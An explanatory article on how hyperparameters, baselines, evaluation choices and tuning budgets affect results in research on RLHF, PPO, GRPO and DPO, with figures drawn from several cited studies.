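# Hyperparameter Tuning and Baselines in Research on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

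## What is tuned in RLHF, and what is a result compared with?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, not to do what a user asks. RLHF starts with a pretrained model, collects comparisons in which people mark the better of two responses, and trains the model to produce the kind of response they chose. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Several related methods have since developed from RLHF.

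Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, but a researcher has to choose the settings that govern training before the run begins. These settings, such as how large a step to take after each batch of examples, are called hyperparameters. A configuration is one complete choice of their values. A sweep is a set of runs that tries several configurations in order to pick one. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher tries for it, or the compute they use to do so. Most papers in this field claim that a new method beats an old one, so the settings of both methods are relevant to the claim.

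### From a pretrained model to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those preferences. A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To turn these scores into preferences, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores and σ is the logistic function,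 which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, generates its own responses to prompts that carry no human labels, and training pushes it towards responses with high scores. The objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

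$$J(\theta)\;=\;\mathrm{mean}_{x,\,y}\,\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is π_θ, with weights θ. The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the policy's responses y, over all the prompts x in the training data. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized.

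Without that penalty, the policy would drift into responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the reward as a proxy that at best correlates with what users want. Optimising hard enough against this proxy improves true quality at first, then reduces it, even as the score keeps rising. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it unavoidable with a learned reward.

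### PPO and GRPO

The early RLHF systems optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the finished response, and at every token the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference model's. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response onwards. Comparing the actual rewards with these predictions gives each token an advantage, Â, which is positive where things went better than expected. The update then maximises, averaged over tokens t,

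$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The clip range ε removes the incentive to change that ratio by more than ε. If ε is 0.2, a run gains nothing from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% before it samples afresh. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a cheap approximation to a trust region, that is, to an explicit limit on how far the policy may move in one update.

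The value function is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to remove it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that response. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. This is one reason why, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often use many more samples per prompt than PPO runs. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

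Either algorithm also works without a reward model if a program can check the answer. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gave a maths response 1 point if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above and used the fact that its best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends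 only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a researcher can compute directly on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathrm{mean}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here y_w is the response that people preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected. The function g measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response has become since training began. The mean is over all preference pairs. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

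In this formula, β scales a difference in log-probabilities. Suppose training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 10 units relative to the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, the formula gives a 73% probability that the preferred response is better. With β = 0.01, it gives only 52%, which leaves more loss to remove by widening the gap. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference, much as a small KL penalty does in RLHF.

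Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing almost no hyperparameter tuning. They reported that they had not meaningfully tuned β, although they used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default elsewhere.

Many variants of this loss have followed. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses in this family, including DPO. Most of them have a parameter called β, but a value tuned for one does not carry over to another. With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and data, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for a variant named SimPO and 0.0003 for another named NCA.

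### The settings and what they do

| Setting | Where it applies | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Every stage | The size of the change to the weights at each update. Too high a rate can damage the model; too low a rate leaves it close to where it started. |
| Batch size | Every stage | How many examples contribute to each update. Larger batches give steadier updates but fewer of them for the same data. |
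| Epochs | SFT, reward model, DPO | How many times training passes through the dataset. |
| β | PPO, GRPO, DPO and most variants | How strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. |
| Clip range ε | PPO, GRPO | How far a token's probability can move before the update stops encouraging it. |
| Samples per prompt | GRPO above all | How many responses the algorithm compares with each other. |
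| Sampling temperature | Reinforcement learning, and evaluation of any model | How varied the responses are. At 0 the model always picks its most probable next token. |
| Stopping point | Every stage | Which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, counts as the result. |

*DeepSeekMath* gives a fairly complete set of hyperparameters for one GRPO run: a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, a KL coefficient of 0.04, 64 samples per question, a batch size of 1,024 and one update after each round of sampling. With only one update, the policy has not changed since sampling when the gradient is computed, so the ratio ρ equals 1 and the clip range has no effect. With several updates per round, the clip range starts to matter. Hyperparameters often interact like this, which is why researchers sweep over combinations instead of tuning one value at a time. Gorbatovski and colleagues planned their main comparison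 around at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, and a full grid of that size would have at least 24 configurations per method.

Researchers don't routinely set the stopping point in a configuration file, so it is easy to overlook, but over-optimisation makes it important. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Reporting the last checkpoint can therefore give a different result from reporting the best checkpoint of the same run.

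Temperature also affects results after training. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their summarisation models, PPO did best at temperature 0, and at high temperatures its performance could fall to that of the underlying model without any preference training. DPO was much less sensitive to temperature. A comparison only at temperature 1 would have shown a larger gap between the two methods than a comparison at their best settings.

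### Seeds, validation sets and test sets

A training run depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples, the initial values of any new layer, and the responses sampled from the policy. The seed is the number that fixes these choices. Repeating a run with the same configuration but different seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. A difference in score between two methods is weak evidence of a difference between the methods themselves unless it is larger than this variation.

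Researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing configurations and checkpoints, and a test set, which they use once, for the score they report. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by user, so the validation and test sets contained no prompts from users in the training set. Otherwise a model could have scored higher because it had trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

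Keeping the validation and test sets separate also prevents the selection process from inflating the reported score. Every measured score is partly noise, so the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If 20 configurations are equally good and each is measured with independent random error, the highest score will on average be almost two standard deviations above the configuration's true quality. A fresh test set removes this bias because its errors did not influence the selection, whereas scoring the winner again on the validation data leaves the bias in place.

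RLHF papers do not always keep tuning separate from the final evaluation, as the textbook rule requires. Rafailov and colleagues measured their summarisation models' win rates on the test set at several temperatures, then used those same results to choose the best temperatures for DPO and PPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose each method's best settings using the same benchmark scores they reported. Neither choice obviously favours one method, since the competing methods were tuned the same way, but the absolute scores are likely to be somewhat too high.

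### Baselines

A baseline is whatever a paper compares its new method with. (Reinforcement learning texts also use the word for the value that PPO or GRPO subtracts from the reward; the two senses have nothing to do with each other.) Five kinds recur in this literature:

- The untrained model, meaning the model as it was before the training under study.
- The same model with a better prompt, for instance one that includes a few worked examples.
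- The SFT model, which shows what preference training adds to plain imitation.
- An older algorithm, such as PPO in a paper on DPO, or DPO in a paper on one of its variants.
- Best-of-N, which samples N responses from an unchanged model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no reinforcement learning, but every query costs N responses.

The choice of baseline changes the size of the result. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but the figure dropped to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples. The second figure is the better guide to what the training achieved, because anyone can write a prompt.

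An older algorithm is harder to use properly as a baseline because someone has to configure it. For a strong baseline, researchers implement the algorithm correctly, tune it with about as much effort as the new method, and evaluate it under its recommended conditions. It should also start from the same model. Clay and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. The original model produced it 0.48% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. When they first used SFT to raise the starting rate to 14%, the same kind of training raised it to 98.7%. If two papers had reported these results for two different algorithms, the difference would have looked like a large advantage for one algorithm.

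### The recurring datasets and benchmarks

In TL;DR summarisation, a model summarises a Reddit post. A judge, usually another language model, compares that summary with one written by a person, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Rafailov and colleagues reported about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, with GPT-4 as judge. Three years later, Gorbatovski and colleagues reported 91.2% for DPO, but they used a newer model and judge, so the rise is not evidence about DPO itself. Seven of their eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. On 500 posts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the task is a poor way to rank methods today.

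UltraFeedback is a training set of preference pairs that covers instruction following, code, creative writing, mathematics and general knowledge. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 61,135 pairs for training and held back 2,000 for validation. Researchers usually evaluate models trained on UltraFeedback with two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a language model judges each response against one from a fixed reference model. Arena-Hard's prompts come from crowdsourced data and are meant to be harder.

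Language models are imperfect judges, with a known bias toward length. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when asked only which summary was better. Changing the instruction also changed whether DPO or PPO won. DPO beat PPO in 47% of comparisons under the simple instruction and 54% when the instruction also asked for concision. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time.

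AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate, a statistical correction that estimates how a model would have fared without the advantage of longer answers. This correction can change how methods rank. In one experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, a DPO variant named ORPO scored 24.1% against DPO's 23.4% with length control, but 17.8% against 20.0% without it. DPO also led on Arena-Hard, by 17.5% to 15.3%. The standard errors on the AlpacaEval figures are roughly one point, so ORPO's length-controlled lead is well within the noise. A paper that reported only the length-controlled rate could still have presented ORPO as the better method.

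## How much do results depend on the settings?

Some settings affect results much more than others. Raising the learning rate sevenfold can leave a working model unable to produce anything usable, while doubling or halving a KL penalty near its best value may change very little. These differences come largely from how each method trains the model.

### Why PPO and GRPO are sensitive

In supervised training, the data do not depend on the model, so if an update is too large and damages the model, the next batch still contains good examples that push it back. In PPO and GRPO, the policy trains on responses it generates itself, so after a damaging update, the next batch comes from the damaged policy. PPO's value function also becomes less accurate just when the policy has changed most, because it learned to predict rewards for the old policy's responses.

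With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, a damaged policy can get stuck, because a prompt gives no reward signal when every response to it fails. If this happens on every prompt, only the KL term, if the run has one, pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

Training can also run smoothly and still produce a bad policy, because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) describes β as a temperature that controls how strongly the reward affects the policy. The effect can be large because the optimal policy contains the factor exp(r/β). Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to produce two responses, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times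 as often when β = 0.1. Yet a one-point lead means only a 73% chance that a person would prefer that response. A small β therefore turns a modest preference into near certainty, even when the reward model is wrong.

Real runs usually stop well short of that optimum. The learning rate and the number of updates determine how close the policy gets to it, so a weak KL penalty that does no harm in a short run may ruin a long one. A reward computed by a program can mislead in the same way if it measures the wrong thing. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

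### How β and the learning rate interact in DPO

DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so it avoids the feedback loop. It is still sensitive to its settings, and the gradient of its loss explains why. Let m be the margin of a preference pair, meaning the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, g(y_w) − g(y_l). The loss for one pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), and the reference model does not change during training, so the gradient is

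$$\nabla_\theta \ell=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Stepping against this gradient makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's contribution to the update. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the margin widens, at a rate that depends on β.

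| β | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 10 | Margin at which the weight reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 4.4 |

At a margin of 10, a pair has almost no effect on the update if β is 0.5, but nearly as much as it had at the start of training if β is 0.01. A margin of 10 is not especially large, because log-probabilities add up over all the tokens in a response. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one stays as likely as before, training reaches this margin by making each preferred token about 10% more probable on average.

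The learning rate controls how quickly margins grow, and β controls how large a margin must be before its pair stops influencing training. With a very low learning rate, all the margins may still be small after one pass through the data. Every weight is then still near 0.5, and β makes little difference. With a high learning rate, margins can reach tens of units early in the run, and β determines which pairs still have any influence. The best learning rate for one β may therefore be a poor choice for another.

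Because the formula has a factor of β at the front, halving β would also halve the size of the first update under plain gradient descent. Most researchers use Adam-type optimisers, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient and so cancel most of this effect.

The margin can also grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. If training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 20 and the rejected response's by 30, the margin still grows by 10. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback. The margin grew as intended, but the preferred responses became much less likely.

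They then compared AlpacaEval 2 win rates for checkpoints from runs with different hyperparameters. As the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, the win rate first rose and later declined, which they attributed to overfitting. A DPO variant that penalised any drop in likelihood performed worse than plain DPO. The best models came partway through the fall in likelihood, and the learning rate, β and the stopping point all affect whether a run ends there. Chen and colleagues proposed penalising only the part of the drop that exceeds a fixed budget. This adds two hyperparameters, the budget and the strength of the penalty.

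### PPO's instability and the TL;DR reproduction

Researchers outside the large laboratories had trouble getting PPO to work on language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) was an early attempt to find out why. It attributed PPO's success to constraints on the policy, such as the clipped ratio and the KL penalty, and introduced a more stable variant called PPO-Max, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

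Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR summarisation pipeline from scratch, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI had run separate sweeps for SFT, the reward model and PPO, but Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 3×10⁻⁶, for all three stages without sweeping it. They trained each model with four seeds and included the failed runs in their analysis. Judged by GPT-3.5, the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also both beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

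That is good evidence that PPO does not need a new learning-rate search for every stage and model size. But Huang and colleagues followed the original setup closely in most other respects, so they benefited from whatever tuning had gone into it.

They also had to get more than 20 implementation details right, and several of these would not appear in a normal table of hyperparameters:

- Many pipelines use the same token to mark the end of a response and to pad short responses to a common length. SFT then ignores the end marker along with the padding, and the model may never learn to stop.
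- Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets slightly different probabilities each time. In PPO, this makes the KL estimate unreliable and moves the probability ratio away from 1 before the policy has changed at all. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.
- The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end marker. If a response had no end marker, they replaced its score with −1.

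A researcher who missed one of these could sweep the learning rate for weeks and wrongly conclude that PPO was at fault.

Another detail, reward whitening, rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard size. Models trained with it won fewer comparisons, but they also wrote shorter summaries. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening, so whitening had lowered the win rate by shortening the summaries.

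Repeating the runs with different seeds revealed a more serious problem. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, but their total reward was still higher, so they were successes by the training objective. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, however, their summaries beat the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and inspection showed that the policy was producing long strings of words without spaces.

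The smallest reward model was probably part of the cause. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. A poor reward model may need a stronger β than a good one. But the policies also differed in size, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same preference data, with β = 0.05 to match PPO. At all three sizes, DPO's implied rewards identified the preferred summary less accurately than the separate reward model. The team listed β as one possible reason, since the reward model's loss doesn't contain it. Using the same β for both methods does not make their settings equivalent. Ji and colleagues showed that when a model cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, reinforcement learning concentrates on that policy's most probable responses, while DPO spreads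 probability more widely to cover all of the policy's responses.

### The learning rate

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that operates web pages by clicking, typing and selecting. A program checked whether each task had succeeded, so there was no reward model to exploit. Their 18 runs varied the learning rate, KL weight, seed, starting model and clip range. They evaluated each run on 55 episodes from 11 tasks and compared it with the supervised model they had started from.

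| Learning rate | KL weight β | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 49.1% |
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 0 | 52.7% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 0 | 49.1% |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 33.3% |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0% |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.10 | 50.9% |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 49.1% |

The gain at the lowest learning rate is within the noise, but the losses at 1×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵ are well outside it and appeared with more than one seed. With no KL penalty, training failed completely at a learning rate less than seven times a harmless one.

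In the run in the last row, the KL penalty prevented the collapse but brought no measurable improvement. The agent succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as the supervised model. A schedule that gradually raised the learning rate and then lowered it also prevented the collapse, again without a reliable gain.

The two harmful learning rates damaged the model in different ways. Gan and colleagues tested this by copying parts of the original model back into the trained one. For the agent trained at the middle rate, restoring either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers recovered its performance on tasks of intermediate difficulty. For the collapsed agent, they had to restore all of the parts.

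The stopping point mattered too. The run at 1×10⁻⁵ reached about 51% early in training and then deteriorated, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no harm.

The same recipe worked well on other tasks. Gan and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the supervised model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one. GRPO could reinforce those occasional successes. Five of six configurations raised the success rate by 12 to 22 points, with the best going from 20% to 42%. The low learning rate, which had no measurable effect on the first set of tasks, produced gains of 12 to 18 points here. A sweep on the first set alone could have led a researcher to reject GRPO, when the problem was that those tasks provided little to reinforce.

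High learning rates clearly hurt the agent when it read pages as text, but the effect was within the noise when it worked from screenshots. An 8-billion-parameter version also got worse at higher rates.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) found that PPO's learning rate involves a trade-off between fast improvement and stability. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, the model improved slowly and steadily. A higher rate gave better accuracy sooner, but accuracy fluctuated much more, so the reported result of such a run depends heavily on which checkpoint the researcher chooses.

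In Gan and colleagues' grid, changing the clip range moved the success rate by at most two points, far less than changing the learning rate did. The clip range may matter more in runs that make several updates on each batch of samples.

### The KL penalty and the group size

The KL penalty works best in a middle range. In Lian's GRPO runs, β values of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the highest accuracy. Smaller values brought no improvement, and 0.04 was clearly worse. DeepSeekMath had used 0.04 for its 7-billion-parameter model. A researcher who copied that value for Lian's smaller model and different task would have made GRPO look weaker than it was. Lian doesn't report repeats with other seeds, so the small difference between 0.0075 and 0.01 means little, but the drop at 0.04 was large.

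*In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a model that controls robots from images and instructions. Accuracy was fairly flat for β between 0.005 and 0.02 and dropped when β was outside that range. A researcher could therefore miss the middle of the range by a factor of two and lose little accuracy. Gan and colleagues' agent was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Doubling it from 5×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵ lowered the agent's score by about 15 points.

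The right β depends on the learning rate, as Gan and colleagues' rescued runs illustrate, and on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. A value near 0.01 is therefore not a safe default, even though two studies favour it.

The number of responses per prompt matters less once it is large enough. Lian saw a clear improvement from two responses to four, but only a marginal one from four to eight. For the robot model, accuracy rose quickly up to 16 responses and then levelled off, while GPU-hours kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of responses. Larger groups of responses give a steadier estimate of the average reward, but they don't protect against a bad learning rate. In Gan and colleagues' runs, groups of 16 or 32 made the agent fail sooner when the learning rate was high.

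Some researchers report very little need for tuning. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families converged on every dataset with a single GRPO configuration (a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, a β of 0.002 and eight responses per prompt). The paper suggests that a modified normalisation in the GRPO loss made training more stable. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so their learning rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for full training. Convergence also doesn't guarantee good performance, since a run can settle at a score that a better configuration would beat.

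*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested many PPO and GRPO configurations on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Some runs stalled, and others oscillated within a small range of KL values. The paper's main figure shows the runs that combined the highest reward gains with smooth learning curves. Those curves fairly represent what the algorithms can do, but give little indication of how a first attempt is likely to go.

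### How large these effects are beside the choice of algorithm

Lian also compared algorithms, including DAPO, a GRPO variant that allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability and drops the KL penalty. DAPO also uses dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Lian trained the models on Countdown and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model scored 48.4%, and the trained models scored within three points of each other: PPO 50.3%, GRPO 50.8%, and DAPO without dynamic sampling 53.3%. In separate tests, dynamic sampling made each training step over 25% longer and did not improve accuracy.

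One evaluation setting, the limit on answer length, had a much larger effect. Lian tested another small model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, with different limits. Its score on Math500, a harder set of maths problems, rose from 52.2% with a limit of 2,500 tokens to 73.4% with 16,000. If two papers used different limits, the gap between their scores could easily be larger than any difference between PPO, GRPO and DAPO.

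The size of the evaluation and the number of training seeds can also matter. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, one configuration looked significantly better than the supervised model under a simple statistical test, but it averaged 49.7% across six training seeds, about the same as the 49.1% baseline.

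Most of these numbers come from small models, since Huang, Lian, Gan, Chen and their co-authors all worked with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that larger models are less sensitive to the settings. The runaway KL divergence in the TL;DR reproduction occurred at 1 billion parameters, and Gan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent kept most of its predictions unchanged at learning rates that degraded the 4-billion-parameter one. Neither result is strong enough to extrapolate to models many times larger. The mechanisms do not depend on size, since a large policy still trains on its own responses and the DPO weight is the same function of β and m for any model. But the learning rate at which a run fails has to be measured again for larger models.

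## What does the search cost, and why do papers leave it out?

Researchers find good settings by training the same model many times with different settings and keeping the best result. Most papers describe only that run. The cost of the other runs limits how many of the compared methods a research group can tune, and how thoroughly it can tune them.

### What belongs in the total

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. One run took about 40 GPU-hours, which is one graphics processor working for 40 hours or 40 of them working for one. The total cost of a result like theirs is

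$$C=S\,(c+e)\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(f_k\,c+e_k)\;+\;A$$

c is the cost of one full training run, e is the cost of evaluating it, and S is the number of seeds used for the chosen configuration. The sum covers the K other runs, including those that crashed. Run k completed a fraction f_k of a full run and cost e_k to evaluate. A is the cost of everything else, such as auxiliary models and data preparation.

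Suppose a group tries 15 configurations at 40 GPU-hours each and repeats the best one with two more seeds. It discards 14 runs and reports three, using 680 GPU-hours before any evaluation. A reader who took the GPU-hours of one final run as the total would underestimate it by a factor of 17.

The last term can be larger than a training run. GAW-PO, a DPO variant, softens the penalty on the parts of a rejected response that resemble the preferred one. Dutulescu and colleagues spent about 63 GPU-hours calculating the weights for this before any training, although they could reuse them in every later run. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) proposes UNM-DPO, another variant, which adjusts the loss for each prompt. To learn the adjustment, the team first trained five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts. If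 every pilot ran for as many updates as the final model, the method would need six times as many updates as plain DPO. The team points out that giving all methods the same final training budget does not make their total compute equal.

Even the runs that a paper mentions add up quickly. The main comparison in *GAW-PO* has eight trained methods. A sweep over seven values of β, for both DPO and GAW-PO, adds 13 configurations, and further tests of the weighting scheme add five. Dutulescu and colleagues also mention a run of SimPO, another DPO variant, in which the model failed to learn. Training each configuration once would take 27 runs and about 1,080 GPU-hours. Training each with three seeds would roughly triple that figure, and any unmentioned trials would add more.

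Evaluation also costs money when the judge is a commercial model. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so comparing 20 configurations on it takes 16,100 judgements. An open reward model is a cheaper judge, but it may give a different configuration the highest score.

### How the number of runs multiplies

A full grid search tries every combination of values, so each additional hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs. Five values each for the learning rate, β, batch size and number of epochs give 625 configurations. At 40 GPU-hours per run, the search would take 25,000 GPU-hours for one method.

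The RLHF pipeline multiplies the count again because each stage builds on the one before. Suppose a group wants to try ten configurations each for SFT, the reward model and PPO. If it settles each stage before starting the next, it needs 30 runs. Tuning them jointly would take 1,110 runs, because the group would train ten SFT models, ten reward models from each of those, and ten PPO policies from each of the 100 resulting pairs.

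The SFT model with the best validation score may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning, though tuning one stage at a time assumes it is. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment, the outcome of reinforcement learning depended heavily on how often the starting model already produced the rewarded answer, which validation loss doesn't measure directly. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their TL;DR reproduction by using a single learning rate for all three stages.

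*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller search in enough detail to count the runs. Its method trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as the reference model for a second DPO run, which starts again from the original model. The paper compares this method with plain DPO and with SimPO. SimPO has no reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, and has an additional setting, γ, for the target margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

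The search had two stages. The first fixed the learning rate at 6×10⁻⁷ and covered seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0, and two values of β with six values of γ for SimPO. The second tested each of the two best configurations at four other learning rates.

| Method | First stage | Second stage | Total runs | Full grid over the same values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 15 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
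| SimPO | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 20 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

The two-stage search needs less than half as many runs as the full grid for DPO and a third as many for SimPO. But it can miss the best combination, because β and the learning rate interact. If a β ranks third at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁷, the search doesn't test it at other learning rates, even if it would have ranked first at 1×10⁻⁶.

The winning values also suggest the ranges were too narrow. Pan and colleagues list 16 final configurations for four models and four training methods. Nine of them use a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, the highest value in the search. For both models the team had fine-tuned from a base model, the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value in the search. When the best value tested is at the edge of a range, a better one may lie outside it. For the Llama base model, DPO's winning configuration had both the lowest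 β and the highest learning rate, so 15 runs may not have been enough to find DPO's best settings. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with a larger Llama model, the best β for DPO was even lower, at 0.003.

If Pan and colleagues searched Pre-DPO over the same ranges as DPO, each model took 65 runs: 15 for DPO, 20 for SimPO and 15 for each of the two versions of Pre-DPO. Four models would take 260 runs, or about 16 for each configuration in the main results.

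Pre-DPO trains the model twice, so the team also compared it with DPO trained for two epochs. On the Llama Instruct model, Pre-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 39.3%, against 35.2% for the longer DPO run. This comparison equalises the final training but not the search, because Pre-DPO used one search for its reference model and another for its own settings.

### Measured development costs

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the impact of development separately for a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs, so counting only the final runs would have missed about a third of the combined total. They noted that most developers do not disclose the impact of development.

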